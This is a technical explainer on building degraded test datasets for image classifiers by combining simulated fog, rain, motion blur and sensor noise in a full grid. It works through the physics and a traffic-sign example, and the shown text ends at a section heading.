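# Building degraded test datasets from combined image transformations for safety-critical classifiers

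## What a degraded test dataset is and why transformations are combined

A degraded test dataset is a copy of an image classifier's test set in which every image has simulated fog, rain, blur or sensor noise added but keeps its original label. Engineers use it to test how well the classifier performs in conditions that are rare in the original images, before anyone relies on the classifier where a mistake can hurt someone.

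An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands of labelled examples. Developers keep some labelled images out of training as a test set, then measure the classifier's accuracy, which is the share of test images it labels correctly.

*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes a well-known test of this kind, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. The researchers took 51,840 images of signs in 43 classes from about ten hours of video, filmed from a car in the daytime in March, October and November 2010, and set aside 12,630 for testing. They kept thirty images of each sign the car passed, so the test set shows 421 physical signs. Neural networks already outperformed human test subjects on the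 benchmark in 2011, and Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) report in *TESTIFAI* that the network they used reached 97.6% accuracy.

That figure is an average over the conditions the car drove through in those ten hours. It amounts to roughly 300 wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether they are scattered at random or concentrated in the dim and smeared images. If the video contained no dense fog, a classifier that misreads every sign in dense fog and one that reads them all correctly could both score 97.6%.

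Filming in real fog takes a lot of driving and yields little data. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), a paper on object detection, the task of finding the cars and pedestrians in a scene, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. They recorded 1.4 million frames and had every hundredth one labelled by hand, which gave them about 1,000 labelled frames of dense fog. They note that thick fog is present in 0.01% of typical North American driving. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, add that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are out in fog, so each foggy frame has less in it to label. Collecting such data is also unsafe, according to *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), and existing datasets are skewed towards clear weather as a result. Specific combinations,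 such as fog of one density with rain of one strength, take even longer to capture.

Degrading copies of existing images avoids waiting for poor conditions to occur. A sign that reads 50 still reads 50 after a program has greyed the image, so a label checked once can be reused for every degraded copy. This works only if the copy has label validity, meaning that it still shows enough for the original label to be correct. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset of computer-generated driving scenes, uses identical annotations for four versions of each scene, one in clear weather and the others at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m.

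Copies also make it possible to isolate the effect of fog. Images taken in real fog show different signs and roads from images taken in sunshine, so a lower score on them could come from the fog or from harder signs. A copy with simulated fog shows the same sign as the original, so only the fog differs. However, simulated fog doesn't fully match real fog, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

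### ImageNet-C and testing one family at a time

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the best-known degraded datasets in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and wrote programs for 15 kinds of degradation: several sorts of noise and blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as JPEG compression. They ran each program at five severities on the ImageNet validation images, which produced the 75 datasets that make up ImageNet-C.

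Researchers call these degradations corruptions or perturbations. This report uses the term transformation family for one kind of simulated degradation whose strength the tester can adjust. The intensity is the physical or numerical setting of that strength, such as visibility in metres for fog or length in pixels for blur. A family's levels are the few intensities the tester chooses for a test. For example, ImageNet-C has 15 families at 5 levels each.

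Its first results showed that gains in accuracy on clean images had carried over only partly to degraded ones. AlexNet, a network from 2012, mislabelled 43.5% of the clean images, and the later ResNet-50 mislabelled 23.9%, or 55% as many. On the degraded images, ResNet-50 made 77% as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the 15 families, and 89% as many on blur that imitates frosted glass. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness, measured as the decline from each network's own clean score, had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

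*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that scores on benchmarks from ImageNet-C's era are levelling off near the top, possibly because recent models train on web images that already contain blur and JPEG artefacts. This makes ImageNet-C a poor test of how a model handles unfamiliar images. It matters much less when checking a sign classifier for a known job, where earlier exposure to blur is welcome. Degraded images also remain difficult for models. In *SpaceDG* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), all 25 models tested on questions about images of indoor scenes did worse on average under nine degradations than on clean images. The settings were harsh, and people's scores dropped too, from 80.4% to 59.5%.

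ImageNet-C applies one family of transformations at a time, so an image may have fog or motion blur but never both. The one exception is accidental: Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a noisy image is also slightly compressed. *TESTNAV* (2026) notes that a benchmark of this design cannot capture interactions, which are the effects of several families together that their separate effects do not predict. Newer benchmarks often still apply one family at a time. For example, *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes four degraded copies of each driving image, one each with glare, fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens.

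### Fog and motion blur together

A moving car's camera blurs whatever moves across the frame while the shutter is open, and this motion blur matters more in fog. Fog reduces contrast more for distant objects, so the classifier has to rely on images of nearby signs, which Stallkamp and colleagues found prone to motion blur.

Fog and blur also damage an image in different ways. Fog fades a sign towards grey but leaves its edges in place, while blur smears the edges but leaves the digits dark against a white background. A classifier may still read the sign under either one alone, but when both are present, the 3 in a "30" and the 8 in an "80" can become nearly the same pale smudge. Arif and colleagues give the example of a lane detector that might work in fog and with motion blur, but fail when the two occur together.

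Other degradations occur together because of how cameras work. Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* that in poor light, a short exposure collects few photons and gives a noisy image. A longer exposure reduces the noise but gives moving things more time to blur. Changing the exposure time reduces one problem but worsens the other, so an image taken from a moving car at dusk is likely to have some of both. Weather conditions also overlap. When fog occurred with rain or snow, Bijelic and colleagues' annotators labelled the scene as rain or snow, so some of their "rain" frames are also foggy.

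Zhou and colleagues report that one model scored 49.1% on clean images, 40.4% on images with haze, and 36.2% on images with haze plus milder motion blur and low resolution.

A few researchers have built test sets that combine degradations. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2021) describes 69 image sets, some of them with two degradations at once. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) combines up to six, and its 160 test sets cover all 30 ordered pairs of six corruptions and a sample of the longer chains. Sampling reduces the work, but it can leave out a combination that the classifier handles badly, whereas the full grid includes every combination.

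### The full grid

Number the families from 1 to $k$. Family $j$ has a set of levels $S_j = \{0, 1, \dots, m_j\}$, where level 0 means that the family is switched off and a higher number means a stronger degradation. A combination is one choice of level for every family, written $\sigma = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$. The full grid is the set of all combinations,

$$S = S_1 \times S_2 \times \dots \times S_k,$$

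which mathematicians call the Cartesian product of the level sets: every possible way of taking one level from each.

Each combination gives one degraded dataset. Let the clean test set consist of $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and let $T_\sigma$ be the program that applies the families one after another, in a fixed order, at the levels in $\sigma$. The degraded dataset for $\sigma$ is then

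$$D_\sigma = \{(T_\sigma(x_1), y_1), \dots, (T_\sigma(x_n), y_n)\}.$$

Every image in $D_\sigma$ gets the same levels. Random details may still differ between images, as they do in ImageNet-C, where no two images have the same fog cloud. The classifier $f$ receives one accuracy score for each dataset,

$$A(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(T_\sigma(x_i)) = y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Arif and colleagues define their tests in the same way, with one score per combination.

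When every family is at level 0, the formula gives $A(0, \dots, 0)$, the ordinary accuracy on the clean test set. "Clean" here means only that the program adds no degradation. Some of the German sign images were already blurred when they were filmed, and the program adds any simulated blur on top of that.

A toy grid with two families, fog and motion blur, each at levels 0, 1 and 2, has nine combinations:

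| | Blur 0 | Blur 1 | Blur 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fog 0** | (0, 0): clean test set | (0, 1): short blur | (0, 2): long blur |
| **Fog 1** | (1, 0): light fog | (1, 1): light fog, short blur | (1, 2): light fog, long blur |
| **Fog 2** | (2, 0): dense fog | (2, 1): dense fog, short blur | (2, 2): dense fog, long blur |

If the clean test set has 1,000 images, each of the nine cells is a dataset of 1,000 images with the same labels. If the classifier gets 870 images right in the cell for dense fog and short blur, then $A(2, 1) = 0.87$. An ImageNet-C-style test applies one family at a time, so it covers only the five datasets in the top row and left-hand column. It misses the other four, in which both families are active (above level 0). Each additional family multiplies the number of combinations, so one-at-a-time testing covers a smaller share of them.

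An adversarial attack searches for small pixel changes that make a particular classifier fail on a particular image. In a grid test, by contrast, the tester chooses the degradations beforehand, models them on the effects of weather and cameras, and applies the same ones to any classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe this as the difference between worst-case and average-case performance.

### The running example

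An invented example illustrates the rest of the method. A vehicle has a forward-facing camera. Separate software finds a traffic sign in the camera's frame and crops it out, and the classifier under test names the sign. The makers intend the system to work at speeds up to 50 km/h, in visibility down to 100 m, in rain up to 10 mm per hour, and in light from full day to dusk. Such a statement of intended conditions is called the system's operating domain ("operational design domain" in standards).

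Each of the four conditions is matched with a family of transformations: simulated fog for limited visibility, simulated rain for rainfall, motion blur for the vehicle's speed, and sensor noise for dusk. Every family has level 0 and three levels of increasing intensity, so $S_j = \{0, 1, 2, 3\}$ for all four, and the full grid has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations. With the families in the order fog, rain, blur, noise, the combination (2, 0, 1, 3) means fog at level 2, no rain, blur at level 1 and noise at level 3.

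The test set has 12,630 images, as many as the German test set, and they are of the same kind. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which publishes the German dataset, each image contains one sign with a narrow border around it, and sizes range from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels. A blur five pixels long covers a third of the width of the smallest image but only 2% of the width of the largest, so the same setting can make a distant sign unrecognizable and leave a near one almost unchanged.

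## Choosing the transformations and simulating them

The running example starts with four families of transformations: fog, rain, motion blur and sensor noise. A tester without such a list has dozens of candidates, and each one they keep multiplies the size of the full grid. A workable procedure is to list everything that can degrade an image between the scene and the stored file, keep those that occur in the system's operating domain, and drop near-duplicates.

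### Listing what can go wrong

A camera's image of a traffic sign can degrade at several stages. Fog and rain affect the light as it crosses the air, and dirt, water drops and poor focus affect it at the windscreen or lens. Movement smears the image during the few milliseconds in which the sensor collects light, and the sensor adds noise. After electronics turn the collected charge into numbers, software may compress them into a file, which leaves blocky artefacts.

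*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) turned this tracing of the light's path into a formal hazard analysis. HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis) is a method that safety engineers use on complex systems. Experts split a system into parts, list each part's parameters, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "more", "less" or "other than" to prompt ideas about what could go wrong. For example, pairing "less" with the transparency of the air suggests fog. Zendel and colleagues combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words. Working through the 884 pairs took a year and produced 947 entries. Some entries concern the arrangement of the scene, such as two lights shining on the same object, and no filter can add those to a finished photograph. The list is most useful for checking whether the tester has missed anything.

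*Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* is a shorter list and is closer to working code. It comes from the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), a software library for degrading test images. For each problem, its table gives the cause, the kinds of camera affected (on the ground, at sea, on drones, on satellites) and the NRTK function that simulates it. For instance, a jitter function with horizontal and vertical amplitudes simulates high-frequency vibration, and another function simulates drops on the lens, given their number and range of sizes. The table lists poor lighting, high ISO settings and overheating as causes of sensor noise.

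Several rows have no matching function, including glare, shadows, dirt on the lens and errors from video compression. A tester who picks transformation families from those a library offers would miss all of these, so testers should list the risks before choosing software. Someone can usually write the missing filter. For example, *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* describes simulated traffic scenes with ten versions each, in which mud covers progressively more of the camera's view.

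### Keeping what the operating domain contains

The makers in the example specified speed, visibility, rainfall and light. They didn't mention snow, but that doesn't rule it out. If the vehicle can drive in snow, the tester has to include it or get the makers to exclude it in writing. Suppose they do exclude it, and add that the lens has a fixed focus and that the classifier receives uncompressed frames. The tester can then sort the candidate transformations as follows.

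| Stage | Candidate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Fog | Keep: visibility down to 100 m |
| Air | Falling rain | Keep: up to 10 mm per hour |
| Air | Snow | Leave out: excluded in writing |
| Glass | Drops and dirt | Test separately |
| Glass | Defocus | Leave out: fixed focus, very little blur at sign distances |
| Exposure | Motion blur | Keep: speeds up to 50 km/h |
| Exposure | Vibration | Merge with motion blur |
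| Sensor | Noise | Keep: light down to dusk |
| File | JPEG compression | Leave out: uncompressed frames |

Testing drops and dirt separately is a compromise. They occur in this domain, but adding them to the grid as a fifth family with four levels would raise the number of datasets from 256 to 1,024.

Taking whichever families did the most damage in other people's tests is a poor substitute for this process. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) provide good evidence of this in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. Their literature search returned 2,943 papers, which they ranked by citations and date and read from the top until ten in a row added nothing new. The resulting catalogue had 38 kinds of perturbation in eight groups: noise, blur, weather, distortion, geometric changes, graphic patterns, colour changes and images redrawn by generative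 models.

They then looked at examples of each kind and removed those that no longer gave a valid driving image. Rotation can turn the road upside down, and shearing can push part of it out of the frame. They also removed reflection and the two generative methods. (Reflection would be even worse for a sign classifier, because it turns "keep right" into "keep left" while the label stays the same.) Zoom blur was too slow, taking 95.6 milliseconds per frame when a simulator running at 30 frames per second allows 33.3. That left 32 kinds. The time limit matters only for tests inside a running simulator, so someone building datasets in advance can still use slow filters.

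Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two networks on the 32 kinds of transformation, each at five intensities. The first, SegFormer, assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. Its overlap with the correct answer, where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 on clean images. The overlap averaged 0.41 under impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), 0.56 under fog and 0.63 under motion blur, and brightness changes did not affect it. The second, DAVE-2, steers a simulated car and sets its speed. The team trained it separately in two simulators, and on clean images it completed every test road in both. With simulated snow, it completed 30% of runs in the first simulator and 96% in the second. With altered contrast, it completed 90% in the first and 52% in the second.

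If the same network design has different weaknesses in two simulators, a list of the transformation families that harmed another system is a poor guide. A harmful transformation may also be irrelevant to the conditions the system will face. Scrambling the colour channels was among the most damaging changes in the first simulator, where DAVE-2 completed only 24% of its runs, but weather does not produce that effect.

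The relevant families are different for medical images. In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) degraded 12 datasets from nine kinds of medical imaging and chose the families separately for each. They added stain deposits and air bubbles to microscope slides; the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves and lettering from the camera's overlay to skin photographs; and speckle, a grainy noise from scattered sound waves, to breast ultrasound. Only JPEG compression, coarse pixels and reduced contrast applied to every dataset.

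The ranking of networks changed too. ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on ImageNet-C, but on *MedMNIST-C* its error was 131.5, relative to 100 for AlexNet. The choice of families may be one reason, but ResNet-50 was also slightly behind on the clean medical images, and Di Salvo and colleagues suspect that the size of the training sets played a part. Still, a good score on general-purpose degradations is weak evidence that a network will do well at a specialised job.

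Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, used AI agents to select the degradations, with one proposing them and another criticising them. When a user explained that a melanoma classifier would run on smartphone photographs from rural clinics, the agents chose varying zoom, uneven lighting, compression and cluttered backgrounds. In the test that followed, modest changes in brightness reduced the classifier's sensitivity, the share of melanomas it catches, from 0.59 to 0.47. The classifier also did markedly worse on real photographs from other hospitals, in which lesions were often off-centre and unevenly lit. An audit takes under ten minutes and costs less than 50 cents, so it is a cheap way to check a hand-made list. However, the agents choose from a catalogue of ready-made functions, so the problem of the missing filters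 applies here too.

### Dropping near-duplicates

The table groups vibration and motion blur into one family because both smear the image along a short path. For less obvious cases, *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) proposes measuring whether two families overlap by checking if training a network on one also makes it robust to the other.

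First they define the robustness of a model $m$ to a family $c$ as its accuracy on the degraded test set divided by its accuracy on the clean one, $R_c^m = A_c / A_{\text{clean}}$. Then they train three copies of the same network: a standard one on clean images, $m_1$ with images degraded by $c_1$ added, and $m_2$ with images degraded by $c_2$ added. The overlap score is

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

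Each fraction is the robustness a network gains against one family when trained on the other, divided by the robustness it gains when trained on that family itself. Suppose the standard network has a robustness of 0.60 to motion blur and 0.70 to vibration. Training on motion blur raises these to 0.90 and 0.85, and training on vibration raises them to 0.80 and 0.90. The first fraction, for vibration, is 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, the second, for motion blur, is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67, and the overlap is about 0.71. A score of 1 means that the families are interchangeable for training, and 0 means that neither helps with the other.

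Laugros and colleagues found that, among ImageNet-C's 15 families, the three kinds of noise overlap heavily, and all the families that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlap substantially. An average over the 15 therefore counts robustness to lost texture several times. DeepAugment, a training method for robustness, cut a network's error score from 81 to 59 on the eight noise, blur and pixelation families, but only from 73 to 63 on the other seven.

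They suggest adding a family to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of those already there. That rule is too strict for a safety test. Noise and blur overlap, so a tester who followed it would have to drop one, although images taken from a car at dusk can have a lot of either or both. The overlap score is more useful for choosing between candidates with the same physical cause, such as three formulas for sensor noise. It also takes a lot of computation, since scoring the 15 families required thirty trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor.

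If a transformation has zero overlap with everything on the list, the list may have a gap. Two simple changes, covering the image's border and covering a random square inside it, had no overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. DeepAugment raised the network's error score on the covered square from 63 to 72. Mud on a lens or a sticker on a sign covers part of an image in much the same way, so good results under fog, blur and noise don't justify skipping the separate test for drops and dirt.

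### Fog

Fog droplets scatter some of the sign's light away from the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere towards it. The standard formula has a term for each effect:

$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,\bigl(1 - t(x)\bigr), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}.$$

Here $J(x)$ is the brightness of pixel $x$ in the clear image and $I(x)$ is its brightness in fog. The atmospheric light $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission $t(x)$ is the share of the sign's light that reaches the camera, and it shrinks with the distance $d(x)$ from the camera to whatever the pixel shows. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the intensity. At $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, fog removes about 3% of the remaining light every metre, which corresponds to a visibility of roughly 100 m.

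A numerical example shows why distance matters. The example's camera has a focal length of 6 mm and pixels 6 micrometres wide, so its focal length is 1,000 pixels. A sign 0.6 m wide and $d$ metres away spans 1,000 × 0.6 / $d$ pixels, or 60 pixels at 10 m and 15 pixels at 40 m. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the sign's black digits are 25, its white background is 200 and the fog is 180.

At 40 m, $t = e^{-0.03 \times 40} = 0.301$. A digit pixel becomes 25 × 0.301 + 180 × 0.699 = 133, and a background pixel becomes 200 × 0.301 + 180 × 0.699 = 186. The difference between them shrinks from 175 to 53. The fog term is the same for both pixels and cancels, so the difference is 175 × $t$. At 10 m, $t$ is 0.741 and the difference is still 130.

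A common shortcut is to use one value of $t$ at every distance. The last column below uses 0.549, the correct value for a sign at 20 m.

| | Clear | Fog by distance | Same $t$ for every sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign at 10 m, 60 pixels wide | 175 | 130 | 96 |
| Sign at 40 m, 15 pixels wide | 175 | 53 | 96 |

The shortcut makes the near sign too hard to read and the far sign too easy. The two errors may partly cancel when averaged over a test set, which makes them easy to miss. But the far sign already has the fewest pixels, and the shortcut leaves it with almost twice the contrast it should have.

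The repair is easy for cropped sign images. A sign is flat and all of it is at nearly the same distance from the camera, so one value of $t$ per image is fine, provided that the program uses the sign's width in pixels to work out that distance for each image. Whole street scenes need a depth map, which records the distance for every pixel.

Many tools simulate fog without a depth map. ImageNet-C's fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, according to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper. The algorithm draws a random cloud-like texture regardless of what lies behind it. The haze function in NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* accepts a depth map, but if the user supplies none, it sets every distance to 1. It also estimates the fog's colour from the average colour of the image. With both defaults,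 the result is effectively a copy with lower contrast, according to NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations*. For cropped signs, the tester should set a grey by hand, because the average colour of a stop sign is reddish and the default fog would be too.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) used estimated depth maps to add fog to videos of drones filmed from the ground, at ten intensities from $\beta = 0.05$ to $\beta = 0.14$. They scored the detector from 0 to 1 on whether it found the drones and how precisely it placed boxes around them. The score was 0.567 on clear images, 0.373 in the lightest fog, 0.188 at the third intensity and 0.022 at the tenth. About 70% of the total loss had occurred by the third intensity, which a test using only clear images and thick fog would not have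 shown.

The videos had no depth maps, so the depth came from a formula in earlier work that makes the centre of the image the most distant part and the edges the nearest. In a frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels, this puts the centre at a distance of 43.8 and the corners at about zero, in arbitrary units. At $\beta = 0.05$, the centre keeps 11% of its contrast and the corners have almost no fog. Most of the drones were near the centre because the camera operators tracked them, so even the lightest fog removed about nine-tenths of their contrast, which explains much of the steep early loss.

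Levy Birkental and colleagues checked the pattern against their data and found that a drone's distance from the centre of the image explained less than 1% of the variation in its apparent size, so the assumed depth had almost nothing to do with real depth. They had expected fog to affect small drones most, but didn't find this. However, the largest drones were the most central and so got the thickest fog, whereas real fog obscures nearby objects least. They call the finding on size inconclusive.

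They also repeated the test with uniform fog at the pattern's average depth. The scores fell along a similar curve but were higher throughout, at 0.492 in the lightest fog and 0.114 in the heaviest. They conclude that the fog's density, not the pattern, determines the curve's shape, which seems right. But the scores themselves also depend on the assumed depth, and a value of $\beta$ describes a real fog only if the distances are in metres. At the same $\beta$ of 0.14, the detector scored five times higher with uniform depth than with the pattern.

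The choice of $A$ also matters, because the detector did worse as the atmospheric light rose from 0.3 to 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1. Most of the study's tests used 0.5, including those on night-time videos, where fog that bright would be odd. In the running example, a program that dims an image to imitate dusk must also dim the fog.

Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, used depth from stereo images, which show a scene from two viewpoints, to add haze and defocus to pictures of people. Some person detectors failed badly after barely visible changes. Their co-author Philip Koopman's blog post about the work, also called *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018), includes a figure with hand-picked worst cases for one detector. A detector gives each possible person a confidence and reports those above a threshold set by the user. The people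 were still present in the images after moderate blur and haze, but to keep detecting them, the user would have to lower the threshold so far that false alarms per image rose by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

How much the depth map matters depends on what the test is for. In some cases, Pezzementi and colleagues could predict robustness to the depth-based versions from tests without depth. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between object detectors' average scores on 15 ordinary corruptions and on 10 that use depth. It recommends the less demanding ordinary set for comparing detectors, except where fog or motion blur is the concern, because the better detector usually scores higher on both sets. The correlation is less useful for a safety test, which has to compare a score with a fixed requirement, because the same detector can score differently on the two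 sets.

### Rain

Fog is steady and only reduces the image's contrast, more so with distance, as *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) points out. Rain reduces contrast in the same way and also adds streaks. In *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), Tremblay, Halder and colleagues simulate the two effects separately and then combine them.

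Most raindrops are too far away to show up individually. In a simulated rainfall of 50 mm per hour seen by a stationary camera, only 1.24% of the drops covered more than one pixel. The rest act like thin fog, with the transmission

$$t(x) = e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d(x)},$$

where $R$ is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and $d$ has to be in kilometres. (In metres, the formula would make ordinary rain opaque within a few steps.) At the example's limit of 10 mm per hour, the coefficient is 0.312 × 4.68 = 1.46 per kilometre, so a sign at 40 m keeps 94% of its contrast. The fog in the worked example left it 30%. At this rainfall, a program that imitates rain by lowering the contrast has left out nearly everything that matters.

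For the streaks, Tremblay and colleagues simulate the paths of all drops larger than 1 mm and paste in a matching streak image from a database for each. They set its brightness from the surroundings, because a drop works like a tiny wide-angle lens and gathers light from a field of view of 165 degrees. White lines of constant brightness, the usual shortcut, stand out too much against a bright sky. Each streak is then blended into the image:

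$$I_{\text{rain}} = \left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{\tau_1}{T}\right) I_{\text{att}} + S\,\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_0}.$$

Here $I_{\text{att}}$ is the image after the fog-like loss of contrast, $S$ is the brightness of the streak and $\alpha$ is its opacity. $T$ is the exposure time, and $\tau_1$ is the time the drop spends in front of one pixel. $\tau_0$ is the corresponding time in the database images and corrects for their different exposure. Streaks are translucent because a falling drop crosses a pixel very quickly and hides the background for only a fraction of the exposure.

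In the simulated rain of 50 mm per hour, 98.7% of the drops were within 4 m of the camera, close enough to pass in front of both near and far signs. A streak two pixels wide therefore covers 3% of the width of the sign at 10 m and 13% of the width of the sign at 40 m. When the test images are crops, a program that scales its streaks to fit each crop would lose this difference.

In a user study, people rated this rain as up to 73% more realistic than earlier methods. It still lacks wet surfaces, reflections and heavy cloud, so Tremblay and colleagues also tried using a generative network to repaint a dry scene as a wet one before adding the streaks. Repainting is risky for a sign classifier because it might turn a 30 into an 80, which would make the label wrong. The Bosch paper *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* reports that image-generating diffusion models are prone to artefacts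 and invented details. One such model drew cyclists so badly that the team largely kept the cyclists from the original simulated image.

Drops on the windscreen or lens need their own filter, such as NRTK's droplet function, because they behave differently from falling rain. They stay in place, bend the light passing through them, appear as blurred patches and can remain after the rain has stopped.

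### Motion blur and defocus

A blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours in the sharp image. The table of weights is called a kernel, and applying it at every pixel is a convolution:

$$B(u, v) = \sum_{i,j} K(i, j)\, J(u - i, v - j), \qquad \sum_{i,j} K(i,j) = 1.$$

The kernel for motion blur is a line of $L$ weights, each $1/L$, along the direction of movement. The intensity is $L$, the number of pixels that the sign crosses while the sensor collects light. For example, suppose a digit stroke two pixels wide, with brightness 25 on a background of 200, is blurred across its width with $L = 5$. Even at the middle of the stroke, the average covers two dark pixels and three bright ones, which gives (2 × 25 + 3 × 200) / 5 = 130. The blur reduces the difference from the background from 175 to 70, and fog that lets through 30% of the light reduces it further to 21.

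The direction of the blur should match the way the camera moves. As a car drives forward, a roadside sign drifts outward from the centre of the view, faster as it gets closer. Blur from forward travel is therefore worst on near signs, whereas fog mostly degrades far ones. On a bend, the camera turns and every sign shifts by about the same amount. Turning at 15 degrees per second with an exposure of 20 milliseconds shifts the image from the example's camera by about five pixels, even for a sign at 40 m. The makers' domain statement gives a top speed but no turning rate, so a tester who used only the speed would underestimate the blur on distant signs.

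A single motion-blur kernel blurs the whole image equally, which is fine for a flat sign in a tight crop. In a whole street scene, nearby objects should blur more than distant ones. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) simulates this by turning the image and its depth map into a point cloud, rendering it from several positions along the camera's path and combining the results.

Defocus uses a disc-shaped kernel, because a lens that is out of focus spreads each point of light into a small disc. Tremblay and colleagues, who use it to soften raindrops, give the diameter of the disc on the sensor as

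$$C = \frac{(d - f_p)\,f^2}{d\,(f_p - f)\,f_N},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the object, $f_p$ the distance at which the lens is focused, $f$ the focal length and $f_N$ the f-number, which is smaller for a wider lens opening. A negative result means only that the object is nearer than the focus distance. Suppose the example's 6 mm lens has an f-number of 2 and is focused at 6 m. The disc is 1.2 micrometres wide for a sign at 10 m and 2.6 for one at 40 m, less than half of a 6-micrometre pixel in both cases. A raindrop 1 m away gets a disc of 15 micrometres, or two and a half pixels.

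That is why defocus is not in the table. With this lens, signs can look badly out of focus only if something has shifted the focus, which a camera check would catch. A camera with a long lens that refocuses during use would need defocus transformations, and probably a depth map to simulate them.

### Sensor noise

Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that lands on a pixel varies by chance from one exposure to the next. This variation is shot noise. If a pixel collects $s$ electrons on average, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{s}$. The electronics add read noise, which has about the same strength $\sigma_r$ at any brightness. Together they give

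$$\sigma = \sqrt{s + \sigma_r^2}.$$

A brighter pixel has more shot noise in absolute terms but less in proportion to its signal. At 10,000 electrons, the shot noise is 100 electrons, or 1% of the signal. At 100 electrons, it is 10 electrons, or 10%.

To imitate dusk, a program converts each pixel of the daytime image to the number of electrons the sensor would collect in poor light. It draws a random count from the Poisson distribution with that mean, adds the read noise, and scales the result back to normal brightness, as a camera does when it raises its ISO setting. The intensity of the family is the amount of light left. Suppose the sign's white background (brightness 200) yields 40 electrons at dusk and its black digits (brightness 25) yield 5, with a read noise of 3 electrons. The noise is $\sqrt{40 + 9} = 7$ electrons on the white and $\sqrt{5 + 9} = 3.7$ on the black. Each electron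 corresponds to 5 steps of brightness, so the standard deviations are 35 and 19 steps.

Many programs instead add Gaussian noise of one fixed strength. At a strength of 27, the average for the digits and background, the digits would be too noisy and the background too clean. Fog brightens the digits of the sign at 40 m from 25 to 133, and the extra light adds shot noise, which raises their standard deviation from 19 to 30. Fixed Gaussian noise would stay at 27, which is too low for the digits in fog. It therefore misses an interaction between two families, which is what the grid is built to find. The program can only reproduce this interaction if it adds the noise after the fog.

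In tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, SegFormer's overlap averaged 0.43 under Gaussian noise and 0.50 under Poisson noise. In one of the simulators, DAVE-2 completed 86% of its runs with Gaussian noise and all of them with Poisson noise. These results suggest that the two kinds of noise may not be interchangeable, but the researchers set the maximum intensity of each by eye, so the two may not have been equally strong.

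NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* makes a related criticism of general-purpose image libraries, which can add noise but don't model a particular sensor. NRTK can take the sensor's pixel size and the share of photons the sensor converts into electrons, which it passes to pyBSM, a library that models camera physics. For a known camera, these figures are worth getting from the manufacturer.

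The formulas for noise, fog and blur apply to amounts of light. Ordinary image files store brightness on a curve that gives dark tones more of the scale, so a program has to undo the curve before adding any of these degradations and reapply it afterwards. Skipping this step gives the noise the wrong strength in the dark parts of the image, such as the digits on a speed-limit sign.

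## Setting the mildest and most severe intensity from the operating domain

A program that adds fog needs a value of $\beta$, and one that adds blur needs a length in pixels. The makers in the running example stated their limits in metres of visibility, millimetres of rain and kilometres per hour, so the tester has to convert them. A tester who picks "severe fog" by eye instead won't know whether a failure happened inside the operating domain.

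### Writing the operating domain down

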